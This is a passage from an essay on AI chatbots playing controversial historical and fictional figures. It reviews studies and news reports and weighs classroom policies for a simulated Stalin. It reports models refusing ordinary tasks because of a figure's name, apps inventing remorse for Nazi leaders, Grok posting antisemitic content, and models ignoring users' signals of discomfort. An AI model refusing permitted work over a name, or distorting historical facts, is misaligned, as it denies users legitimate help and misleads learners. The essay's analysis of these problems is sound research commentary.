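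All the explanations predict many refusals when the model plays Stalin in the original hiring task. They differ in the other conditions:

| Explanation | Harmless task, playing the figure | Hiring task, name only mentioned | Hiring task, unnamed person with the same views | Hiring task, unnamed person with the same temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined risk of name and task | Many for the most notorious names only | Some | Some | Few |
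| Name as a warning sign | Many | Many | Few | Few |
| Refusal to voice an ideology | Many | Few | Many | Few |
| Greater alertness to harm | Few | Few | Many | Some |
| Perceived character | Many | Few | Few | Many |

Some of these predictions are firmer than others. For instance, a passing mention might make the model slightly more alert to harm, and a description of Stalin's temperament could be sinister enough to do the same. Combined risk and greater alertness are the hardest explanations to tell apart. They differ most clearly in how the model should behave when it plays Hitler in a harmless task. If that result is ambiguous, the harmfulness pattern could help.

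The wording needs to vary as well. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues used six wordings to ask ChatGPT to describe a person from a particular group. The phrase "language model", usually a sign of refusal, appeared in none of the answers for two wordings, 67% and 77% for two others, and all of them for the remaining two. With only one wording, they could have concluded that ChatGPT always refused or that it never did. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used nine wordings, combining three phrasings of the question with three levels of strictness about the answer, and the same approach would work here.

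The experiment could use ten figures, four kinds of prompt, two tasks, nine wordings and 100 job ads. That makes 72,000 prompts for each model, less than a quarter of what the hiring study used for a single figure. Each combination of figure, prompt type and task would have 900 answers, enough to estimate a refusal rate to within about three percentage points if the answers were independent. The real uncertainty would be larger because answers to the same wording tend to be alike. Running the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B would allow comparison with the original result, and including several current models would show whether the cause is the same in other models.

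Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi could use the answers they already have to test whether the task contributes to the model's refusals as Stalin. With no persona, the model refused about 20,000 ads. If the task contributes, the model should also have refused most of those ads as Stalin, compared with only about 57% of them, or 11,000, if the ad made no difference. A badly garbled ad might cause a refusal with any persona, so the researchers would need to read a sample of the ads refused in both cases before drawing a conclusion.

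## What happens when a model agrees to play a morally bad figure?

A model that agrees to play a character can still play them badly. Suppose a pupil asks a simulated Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, to explain his actions. The model might give the justifications the real Himmler used. It might also soften him into a vague official who regrets "difficult times", make him repent outright, step out of the role to add a warning, or have him rant, though the real Himmler was calculating. A study of refusals would count most of these replies as answers, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence of how well a model plays the character.

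### The Historical Figures app

In January 2023, software engineer Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures Chat, an app that used GPT-3 to simulate more than 20,000 people. They included Gandhi, Einstein, Princess Diana and the cult leader Charles Manson, according to Popular Science's *'Historical' AI chatbots aren't just inaccurate*. The app's store page described it as educational and suitable for anyone over nine. The app also offered Heinrich Himmler and Joseph Goebbels, and it charged users a fee to chat with Hitler.

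When the *Washington Post* tried the simulated Himmler, he replied that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had come to "regret the terrible acts that were committed in my name". Bunk published the extract as *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*.

Other users got different answers. The Jerusalem Post reported that the simulated Himmler and Goebbels had denied any involvement in the Holocaust. When NBC News tested the app, its Hitler called the killing of the Jews "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary", because they "posed a threat to Germany". Such variation is unsurprising if a model is an improviser, as Shanahan and colleagues suggested. Nothing in the app seems to have specified whether Himmler was sorry, so the answer could change from one conversation to the next.

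Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania who had taught history, asked a chat app's simulated Henry Ford about his antisemitism. Ford answered that the articles he had published "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them", as The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) reported. He also said his reputation rested on "a few isolated incidents". Cooper said it was as if the ghosts of the app's historical figures had all "hired the same PR consultants". The app also accepted false premises. When Cooper asked the simulated Fred Trump about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, it described the game in detail.

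Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, raised a broader objection, telling Popular Science that the chatbot hides where its knowledge comes from and gives a single narrative, whereas historians have several and cite their sources. Every conversation in the app began with a warning that it might not be accurate, but pupils could not tell from a general warning which sentences to doubt.

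The reason the app made its Nazis apologise is uncertain. The Forward found an online discussion in which someone pointed out that GPT-3 flags controversial content, and the developer acknowledged this as a limitation. That suggests safety measures played a part. The wording of the app's prompts could also have mattered, and GPT-3 may simply have tended to produce polite, conciliatory text.

### Why invented remorse is a factual error

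Whether a person regretted something is a biographical fact, and leading Nazis left good evidence about it. In October 1943, Himmler told SS officers in Posen that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history, and a recording of the speech survives. Hitler's political testament, dictated the day before he killed himself, still blames the Jews for the war. A simulated Himmler who says he never meant to go so far is therefore wrong about his aims as well as his feelings. He is also wrong about his role, since the phrase "committed in my name" makes him sound like a bystander.

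A model that makes every figure repent also erases real differences between them. At the Nuremberg trials, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, accepted a share of responsibility for the regime's crimes but denied that he had known about the extermination. A simulated Speer who voiced some regret would fit the record. A pupil could usefully ask how sincere he was, but that question makes no sense if the simulated Himmler and Goebbels sound just as sorry.

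Ford is a harder case than the news reports suggest. In 1927 a public apology for his newspaper's attacks on Jews appeared under his name, but Louis Marshall, a Jewish community leader, had drafted it. Historians doubt that Ford meant it, and in 1938 he accepted a medal from Nazi Germany. The simulated Ford's regret therefore has some basis, but the claim of a "few isolated incidents" does not, because the newspaper had published such articles for years.

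Models can also soften their portrayals of victims. In January 2025, the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried a simulated Anne Frank that the company SchoolAI offered to schools. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that when Schönemann asked about responsibility, the chatbot suggested remembering "the importance of learning from the past" instead of "focusing on blame". Schönemann said the chatbot violated "every premise of Holocaust-education".

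When asked who killed her, SchoolAI's simulated Anne Frank said she "died of illness in a concentration camp" and then talked about building a better future. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) attributes this answer to the company's prompt, which had told the model to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the theme of a lesson. If the company is right, an app's instructions can soften a model's answers, as can the model's safety training. SchoolAI changed the prompt so that the model adds a note, outside the character's voice, naming the Nazi regime as responsible.

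The corrected answer has a subtler fault. After describing her death in Bergen-Belsen, the simulated Frank says, "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people." The real Frank wrote something similar in her diary in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest, but nobody knows whether she still believed it in the camp.

### Playing villains from novels

These cases are anecdotes, and people tend to share the worst answers. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the problem systematically with fictional characters. For their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort 54,591 portrayals into four moral levels and label each character with traits such as "brave" or "manipulative". Only 2.6% of the portrayals were of villains, so they built a test set of 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level.

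The prompt told the model that it was "an expert actor" and gave it the character's profile and the scene. A second language model then looked for moments when the performance did not fit the character, and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

D is the sum of the severities, M is the highest single severity, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for longer dialogues, which have more room for mistakes.

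In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1's portrayal lost 5 points for giving away valuable information and 3 for open rage. If Maeve spoke six times, it would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, kept her smiling and calculating, and lost 4 points for one reckless provocation. With the same number of turns, it would score 3.5.

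The averages for 18 models and model settings were:

| Moral level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Virtuous and selfless, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Self-serving and manipulative, but not necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| Villains | Set on harming others, such as Joffrey in *A Song of Ice and Fire* | 2.62 |

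Most of the drop in performance came between flawed characters and egoists, so models seem to have trouble playing selfish characters even when they aren't outright evil. The pattern was the same whether the prompt said "You are" or "You are playing the role of", and letting models reason before answering did not help.

The fall in scores is consistent but not large. Each point of severity lowers the score by at least 0.5, so the difference of 0.59 between paragons and villains is about one extra minor slip per character. Four fewer turns of dialogue would lower the score by about the same amount, so part of the gap could arise if models gave villains fewer turns.

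Among the negative traits of villains, models had most trouble with "hypocritical", "deceitful" and "selfish", which had average penalties of 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. Yi and colleagues argue that these traits conflict directly with training to be honest and helpful. They also observe that models replace manipulation with shouting, as Claude did with Maeve. The app's Nazis were similar in that the model lost the character's reasoning. But the trait scores don't clearly support the training explanation. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than deceitful ones, and even loyal paragons (3.43) did worse than cruel villains (3.33), although no safety training discourages loyalty.

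General quality as a chatbot did not predict how well a model played villains. Yi and colleagues compared each model's score for playing villains with its rating on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GLM-4.6 came first for villains but tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena but came 14th for villains. Across all 18 entries, the correlation between the two scores works out at about 0.04, or practically zero. However, nearly all of these models were near the top of Arena, so a comparison that included much weaker models might find a stronger link.

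Yi and colleagues also conclude that scores drop most for models with strict safety training, with Claude as their main example. The evidence for this is thin. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.67 to 0.75 from paragons to villains, depending on whether it reasoned first, but the score of Grok 4 Fast, which is not known for strictness, fell by 0.72 to 0.75. The study also did not measure how strict each model's training was.

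Because all the characters come from fiction, the results apply only indirectly to historical figures. A high score means the performance matched a list of traits. For Himmler, the list might include "cruel" and "fanatical", and a model could match it by making him rave, although the real Himmler was known for a dry, pedantic manner. The test also could not detect an invented fact about a real crime. A famous dictator's name may make a model more cautious than Joffrey's does, so the loss of quality could be greater for real people. On the other hand, the model was trained on Hitler's actual speeches, which could help it imitate him.

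### What training changes

A follow-up gives better evidence that training causes some of the softening. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) had five open models play 211 characters, some from well-known films and series and others newly invented. In three-character scenes, the models scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower, depending on the model, when most of the characters were immoral. Whether a character was famous made little difference, though every prompt included a detailed profile.

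Jun and colleagues then compared OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training widened the gap between moral and immoral scenes from 4.53 to 7.63 points. Fidelity to immoral characters fell from 13.44 to 7.01, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67. Preference training is not the whole cause, because some gap existed before it. They suggest that immoral profiles may also be harder to play because they contain more conflict and manipulation.

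The damage was greatest in the characters' morals and goals and smallest in surface personality traits such as how outgoing they were. If the same is true of historical figures, a model playing Himmler might reproduce his manner but not his aims, which are what a history pupil most needs to understand.

Jun and colleagues could partly reverse the effect without retraining. They ran the model twice for each token, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed, and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of scores:

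adjusted score = z₁ + α(z₁ − z₂)

Here z₁ is a token's score with the full profile, z₂ is its score with the immoral parts of the profile removed, and α sets the strength of the adjustment, which was 1 in the study. If a threatening word scores −2 with the full profile and −3 without the immoral parts, its adjusted score is −1, so the model becomes more likely to use it. On the small model Qwen3 8B, this adjustment raised fidelity to immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38. The share of their lines that a safety classifier flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

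This result also eases the concern that the language model used as the judge in both studies might prefer nice characters. If it did, making the villains nastier should have lowered their scores. Human raters in the study by Jun and colleagues found the same trend.

### Decisions and breaks in character

A model can also keep a character's voice but choose according to conventional ethics. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models almost 24,000 dilemmas in which the values of an invented role, such as maximising profit, conflicted with conventional ethics. Twelve of them chose the ethical option more often than not. GPT-4.1 followed the role's values 58.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 12.6% of the time. Making the dilemmas harder had little effect.

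Some of these choices may have been in character. Lai and colleagues had GPT-4o write role values that opposed the ethical ones, even for a trade compliance officer deciding whether to report a problem with a shipment. Most compliance officers would presumably report it. For a historical figure, researchers could instead use decisions the person is known to have made.

In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had models play a menacing opponent in a game, with instructions to stay in character but respect any signal that the player was uncomfortable. A language model simulated players who each tested one of these rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of its conversations, most often when the player tried to step outside the game. Two open models instead ignored players' signals of discomfort, Qwen3 32B in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 31B in 62%.

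Ghate and colleagues designed the conversations to find failures, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. Still, given the same instructions, one model dropped the role too easily and the others kept it too long. A model playing Stalin might similarly interrupt an answer to lecture on totalitarianism, or stay in character when a distressed pupil asks it to stop.

### When the voice is faithful

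A faithful portrayal can repeat false claims that the person sincerely made. When the app's Hitler said the Jews had threatened Germany, he was closer to the real Hitler than when he spoke of a terrible mistake. The claim accurately reflects Nazi propaganda, but it is false. A historian would put it in quotation marks and supply the context, but a chatbot speaking in the first person does neither unless told to.

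In January 2024, Gizmodo described "Adolf GPT", a custom version of ChatGPT whose maker had uploaded *Mein Kampf*. It would read out passages on request. A model can also adopt a similar voice without being set up as a historical persona. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes on X and began calling itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported.

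*Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily models state false history when a user wants it. The researchers collected 500 disputed events from 45 countries and wrote a factual account of each and a revisionist one, which distorts the record for political ends. They asked five models about each event in 11 formats, including textbook chapters, museum labels and social media posts. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The researchers then repeated the test with prompts that openly asked for the revisionist version.

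| Model | Not closer to the facts, neutral prompt | Not closer to the facts, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

With neutral prompts, models rarely endorsed the false account outright. The study gives conflicting figures for how often this happened, but the other categories make up 99.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's non-factual answers, which leaves less than 1% for endorsement. More than half of that model's non-factual answers left out or toned down the worst facts. Ortu and colleagues give the example of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". Grok-3-mini more often presented the two accounts as equally valid.

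The exact percentages may be imprecise. No historians took part, and the three judges agreed only 78% of the time on whether an answer was factual. Some formats, such as a debate with a paragraph for each side, make a non-factual rating likely whatever the model would say if asked directly. A few of one judge's figures are identical for different models, which may be a copying error. But these problems could not plausibly explain a rise from about one answer in five to nine in ten.

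The study did not use personas, but its results could apply to them, because asking a model playing Stalin to explain the famine of 1932–33 in Ukraine is in effect a request for the official Soviet version, which denied that there was a famine. The model might comply as readily as models did with the study's open requests, give a softened answer in which Stalin admits to "agricultural difficulties", or offer an apology that he never made. Testing models on the same 500 events with and without a suitable persona would show which response is most common.

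Propaganda probably does more harm than invented remorse when a user believes it, because it is a lie about the victims. But invented remorse may be harder to notice. A pupil who hears Hitler call mass murder necessary has some reason to be on guard, but an apologetic Himmler sounds reasonable and agrees with what the pupil already thinks about the crime. Ortu and colleagues make a similar point about toned-down accounts of history, whose professional tone gives readers little reason to be suspicious.

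## Should models play controversial figures, and on what terms?

Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot to play Stalin and explain collectivisation to a class of 15-year-olds. Collectivisation was the campaign, stepped up in 1929, that forced Soviet peasants onto collective farms. An accurate Stalin would defend the policy and lie about the famine that followed. The model could refuse, play him with corrections, describe his views in its own voice, or answer only from documents. Historians, teachers, researchers and the families of the dead disagree about what it should do, and the AI companies' published rules don't settle the question.

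### What the developers' rules allow

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). The weakest are guidelines, which context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The strongest are root rules, which no user or app developer can override, so adopting a persona does not release a model from them.

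Two root rules matter when a model plays Stalin. One forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence", but allows factual or critical discussion in historical analysis and education. The other forbids hateful content about protected groups, with a similar exception. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites. The model may quote a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if it labels the line as propaganda and explains the harm, but giving only the quotation and its date breaks the rule. In another example, a recruiting pamphlet for the Islamic State is unacceptable even with a disclaimer.

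A Stalin who speaks in the first person falls between these cases. The lesson is educational, but OpenAI's exceptions are for discussion "from an objective point of view", and Stalin's defence of his own policy is hardly objective. The rule on hateful content also fits him badly. It lists race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, followed by "etc.", but does not name class. In December 1929 Stalin called for the elimination of the kulaks, the better-off peasants, as a class. A model that applied only the named categories might block Hitler's attacks on Jews but allow Stalin's attacks on kulaks.

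OpenAI has since replaced this version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI on 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with essentially the same order of authority. The approach to a simulated Stalin is therefore probably much the same, although individual rules may have changed. The students' ages could also matter, because OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

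Anthropic has one document for the people who use its model, Claude, and another for Claude itself. The first, the *Usage Policy* (version in force since 12 November 2026), bans impersonating real people to mislead an audience but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The exemption doesn't mention teaching, but a teacher who tells students they are using a simulation isn't misleading them. Anthropic is mainly concerned with deception on a larger scale. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

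The policy also bans "deceptive or misleading information" about people and events, which is harder to apply when a model plays Stalin. The model would misrepresent the famine by denying it, but would misrepresent Stalin by admitting it and apologising. Anthropic does not specify whether labelling the conversation as a simulation would solve either problem.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules" for Claude's conduct. Judgment can deal with cases that nobody anticipated, but it makes the model's response harder for a teacher to predict. The constitution also contains some firm rules. One, which Mowshowitz quotes and discusses in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even when it is playing another AI persona. If the same holds for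 historical personas and a pupil sincerely asked, Claude would have to disobey the part of Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin prompt that forbade any mention of being an AI.

Character.AI, whose users create characters and chat with them, has shown a notice in its chats since late 2024 telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction. In November 2025, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with characters, which ruled out the lesson on collectivisation. The notice would not help an adult learner much, because some of what a simulated Stalin says will be true.

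### Historians and Holocaust educators

Ekaterina Babintseva criticised the Historical Figures app for hiding its sources and giving a single narrative. She worries less about cheating than about people losing the ability to understand how knowledge is made. She told Popular Science that single narratives exist only in totalitarian states, which try to suppress competing accounts. A simulated Stalin who explains collectivisation unchallenged comes uncomfortably close to giving users that kind of narrative.

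A defender could reply that the same model can also play a peasant who lost his farm, or an official sent to seize grain, so that pupils hear several accounts. This addresses the problem of a single narrative but not the missing sources. One model would produce all three characters, and pupils could not trace what any of them said to a source.

Simulated victims raise a further objection. Henrik Schönemann complained that SchoolAI's simulated Anne Frank avoided assigning blame, which a better prompt could mostly fix. But even a flawless version would attribute new words to a murdered girl who left her own diary. Errors would also do more damage than in most other portrayals, because Holocaust deniers could use them to cast doubt on real testimony.

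Recorded interviews are an alternative that keeps the conversation without inventing anything. For Dimensions in Testimony, the USC Shoah Foundation filmed Holocaust survivors answering hundreds of questions each. When a visitor asks a question, the software plays the recorded answer that fits best. It can pick the wrong clip, but the survivor said every word and agreed to take part. The method requires filming people's answers while they are alive, so it can't be used for Frank or Stalin.

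### Teachers and designers

Salman Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has defended Khanmigo's simulated Harriet Tubman by arguing that an imperfect tool is better than none. The argument is reasonable if pupils would otherwise learn nothing about her. Some pupils who would never read Stalin's speeches might spend half an hour questioning a chatbot that plays him.

The technology writer Douglas Rushkoff gave Popular Science a more limited defence. He would rather see AI used to try out ideas on dead people than to replace the living, because talking to the dead is at least "something we can't do otherwise". But he suspected the app's makers had chosen its characters to attract news coverage.

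The main difficulty is that a pupil who questions a simulated figure gets practice at questioning but learns nothing reliable about the real person. When a real witness contradicts himself, the questioner learns something about him. But if a simulated Stalin gives two conflicting accounts of the grain quotas, the contradiction may come only from the way the model generates answers.

A teacher can get around this by having the class study the chatbot itself, checking its answers against documents. This seems to me the easiest classroom use to defend, but it requires a teacher, and someone using a commercial app alone doesn't have one.

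### Researchers

Underwood and colleagues want models that can represent how people in the past thought, including views that are now offensive. A model that gives everyone modern attitudes is no use for studying opinion in 1914.

Refusals would bias the results of such research as well as reduce the number of answers. Suppose a researcher asks a model playing a politician 100 questions, and the real politician would have given extreme answers to 40 of them. If the model refuses 20 of those 40 and answers everything else as the politician would have, 20 of the remaining 80 answers are extreme. The share of extreme answers falls from 40% to 25%, so the politician looks more moderate than he was.

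This is a good argument for letting researchers use less restricted models, but a weak one for offering the same portrayal to the public. A historian can run an open model on a university computer, record every refusal and publish the prompts. A chat app that gives anyone a persuasive imitation of Hitler has none of these safeguards, and a more faithful portrayal would also be more effective propaganda.

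### The dead and their families

In October 2025, OpenAI temporarily stopped its video app, Sora, from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. His estate had requested this after users made disrespectful ones. OpenAI also said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask it not to use those figures' likenesses. The argument for these limits is that the dead cannot agree to a portrayal or correct it, and it affects their living relatives.

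A family veto is a problem because relatives have their own interests. In 2009, Stalin's grandson, Yevgeny Dzhugashvili, sued the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* over an article that held Stalin responsible for ordering killings, and lost. A family veto would have let him block any simulated Stalin he considered unflattering. Biographers and playwrights have generally not needed a family's permission to portray the dead, and there seems to be little reason to require it for a history lesson.

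A family's claim probably deserves the most weight when the person died recently, or was a private individual whom events made famous. Laws set time limits, but these vary widely. In Germany, the commercial part of a person's right to their name and image lapses ten years after death, while in California it can last for 70. Neither rule was written for simulated conversations, in which a convincing imitation of someone's opinions could upset a family without using the person's face or voice.

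### Do pupils learn more?

Most of these arguments depend on what pupils learn from a conversation, and there seems to be no published controlled trial comparing a simulated historical figure with the same material in another form. Popularity is weak evidence of learning, because visitors may enjoy talking to a simulated van Gogh and still leave with false beliefs about him.

A fair trial of the Stalin lesson would need at least three groups. One would read extracts from his speeches with a teacher's notes, another would question a simulated Stalin, and the third would question a chatbot that discusses him in the third person. Without the third group, nobody could tell whether any benefit came from the role-play or from being able to ask questions. A couple of weeks later, researchers should test pupils for false beliefs as well as knowledge of facts, and ask them where each claim came from.

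The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

pupils. For a small but useful difference of d = 0.2, that is 392. But pupils in the same class tend to get similar results, so assigning whole classes to each method multiplies the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ measures how alike classmates are. With classes of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, and each group needs about 1,330 pupils, or 53 classes. An enthusiastic report from one or two classrooms therefore can't show much either way.

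### Four policies for one lesson

The simplest policy is to refuse. The model tells the teacher that it won't play Stalin and perhaps offers to discuss him instead. It makes no false statements about the famine, but the class learns nothing from it, and the teacher may turn to a less careful model. Refusing based on a figure's name is also the policy most likely to treat figures unevenly. In the hiring study, the model refused far more often as Stalin than as Elvis Presley on the same task.

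A second policy is to have the model play Stalin but add notes outside his voice. The model might say, as Stalin, that the collective farms have saved millions of poor peasants from ruin, and then note that he made this claim in February 1933, during a famine that killed millions. The note has to be specific, unlike the general warning in the Historical Figures app. Similarly, in OpenAI's leaflet example, the model has to explain what is wrong with the words it quotes.

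Even a good note corrects only the falsehoods that the model detects. If a simulated Stalin mentions a conversation with a farm chairman that never took place, the note may not correct it, because the model writing the note also invented the conversation. The frame doesn't stop the model from playing Stalin as a ranting caricature either. It can also be unfair if only villains get notes, since a simulated Churchill discussing the Bengal famine of 1943 needs them too.

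Under the third policy, the model describes Stalin without playing him. It can explain that he wanted grain to feed the cities and pay for industry, that he blamed shortages on kulaks and saboteurs, and that historians disagree about to what extent he intended the famine to kill Ukrainians. Only this policy, of the four, lets the model present such a disagreement naturally. However, students don't hear Stalin's voice, so they lose some sense of how persuasive he could sound. Writing in the third person doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Ortu and colleagues found models toning down atrocities in ordinary textbook prose.

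The fourth policy is to let Stalin speak only from documents, with a citation for each answer. However, his accounts vary with the audience. In "Dizzy with Success", a *Pravda* article of March 1930, he blamed local officials for forcing peasants into collective farms. In August 1942, according to Churchill's memoirs, he told Churchill in private that collectivisation had been a terrible struggle, but necessary. A system that retrieved only the article would give the class the official excuse. If it also retrieved Churchill's account, and gave the date and audience for each, students could see that Stalin changed his story.

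Citations also don't guarantee that a model will use its sources correctly. A simulated Hedy Lamarr, shown at an exhibition in Bergen in 2024, placed her film *Ecstasy* in the 1940s, although the prompt contained the correct date, 1933. Pupils would need to be able to open the cited document and check the answer against it.

OpenAI's 2025 rules made this fourth policy somewhat easier by allowing a model to translate, summarise or paraphrase sensitive text that the user had pasted in, even if it was not allowed to write such text itself. A link or a title was not enough. A model would therefore have had clearer permission to paraphrase a Stalin speech that a teacher had pasted in than to compose a new one.

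| Policy | Accuracy | Stereotyping | Uneven treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No false claims, but no information | No caricature, but the person is missing | High if the name triggers the refusal |
| Play with a visible frame | Corrects known falsehoods and misses invented details | Caricature can remain | Low only if every figure gets notes |
| Describe in the third person | Good for disputed questions, though models may soften the facts | Less exaggerated speech, but reputation may dominate | Depends on the model's view of the person |
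| Play from cited documents | Good for what the person said, which may itself be false | Less room to fill gaps with clichés | Favours people who left many writings |

The last cell of the table matters because a policy of using only cited speakers would exclude people who left no writing, such as Sacagawea and most of the peasants who starved under Stalin. In a lesson on the famine, Stalin would get nearly all the lines, because the Soviet edition of his works runs to 13 volumes.

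For this lesson, I think it's best to use documents with a visible frame and add a third-person account of the people Stalin's documents leave out. If few of a figure's words survive, description alone is safer. There are still reasons to refuse some requests, such as one for new propaganda to post online, but those reasons depend on what the user wants the model to produce and apply to any figure.

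### Who decides that Margaret Sanger is controversial?

The model in the hiring study may have picked up its caution about Sanger from its training, without anyone at Meta deciding on it or discussing her. The label came from Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi.

There are good reasons for the label. In 2020, Planned Parenthood of Greater New York announced it would remove Sanger's name from its Manhattan clinic because of her support for eugenics. But Winston Churchill, another of the 99 figures, also supported eugenics and was a vice-president of the first International Eugenics Congress in 1912. The model refused less often when playing Churchill than when playing Sanger. If eugenics is the reason for caution, that caution should apply to both. If the reason is that Americans still argue about birth control and abortion, then an American dispute is affecting how a model answers job ads from India.

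Stalin's reputation varies even more. In a 2019 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 70% of Russians took a positive view of his role in the country's history, while Ukrainian law has treated the famine as genocide since 2006. Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese models described Soviet leaders more favourably than American models did. If refusals follow reputation, a Chinese model might play Stalin but decline to play a Hong Kong activist, and an American model might do the reverse. They did not test refusals, so this is a guess. If it is right, a school in Kenya that chose an app would also be adopting another country's judgement of both figures.

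Letting each country set its own list would not help much. A Russian education ministry could then ask for an admiring portrayal of Stalin, and the pupils who most need another account would be the least likely to get one. A better approach is to apply the same terms to every figure and base refusals on what the answer would contain. The model would then treat the hiring question the same way whether it was playing Sanger, Churchill or Elvis.

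A figure's name does carry some information about why a user is asking. People who ask for a speech by Hitler are presumably more likely to want propaganda than people who ask for one by Shakespeare. But if 5% of the requests for Hitler had a bad purpose, refusing them all would turn away 19 legitimate requests for each bad one, and wouldn't stop somebody from asking for the same speech from an unnamed dictator. A name could reasonably make a model check its answer more carefully, but that is different from refusing to choose between Mr. X and Ms. X.

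Developers could also publish refusal rates for a fixed list of figures and tasks, in several languages. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argued for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Published rates would show unintended differences in how a model treats two people, which OpenAI's public written rules don't show. Historians from different countries could then debate the choice of figures as well as the results.
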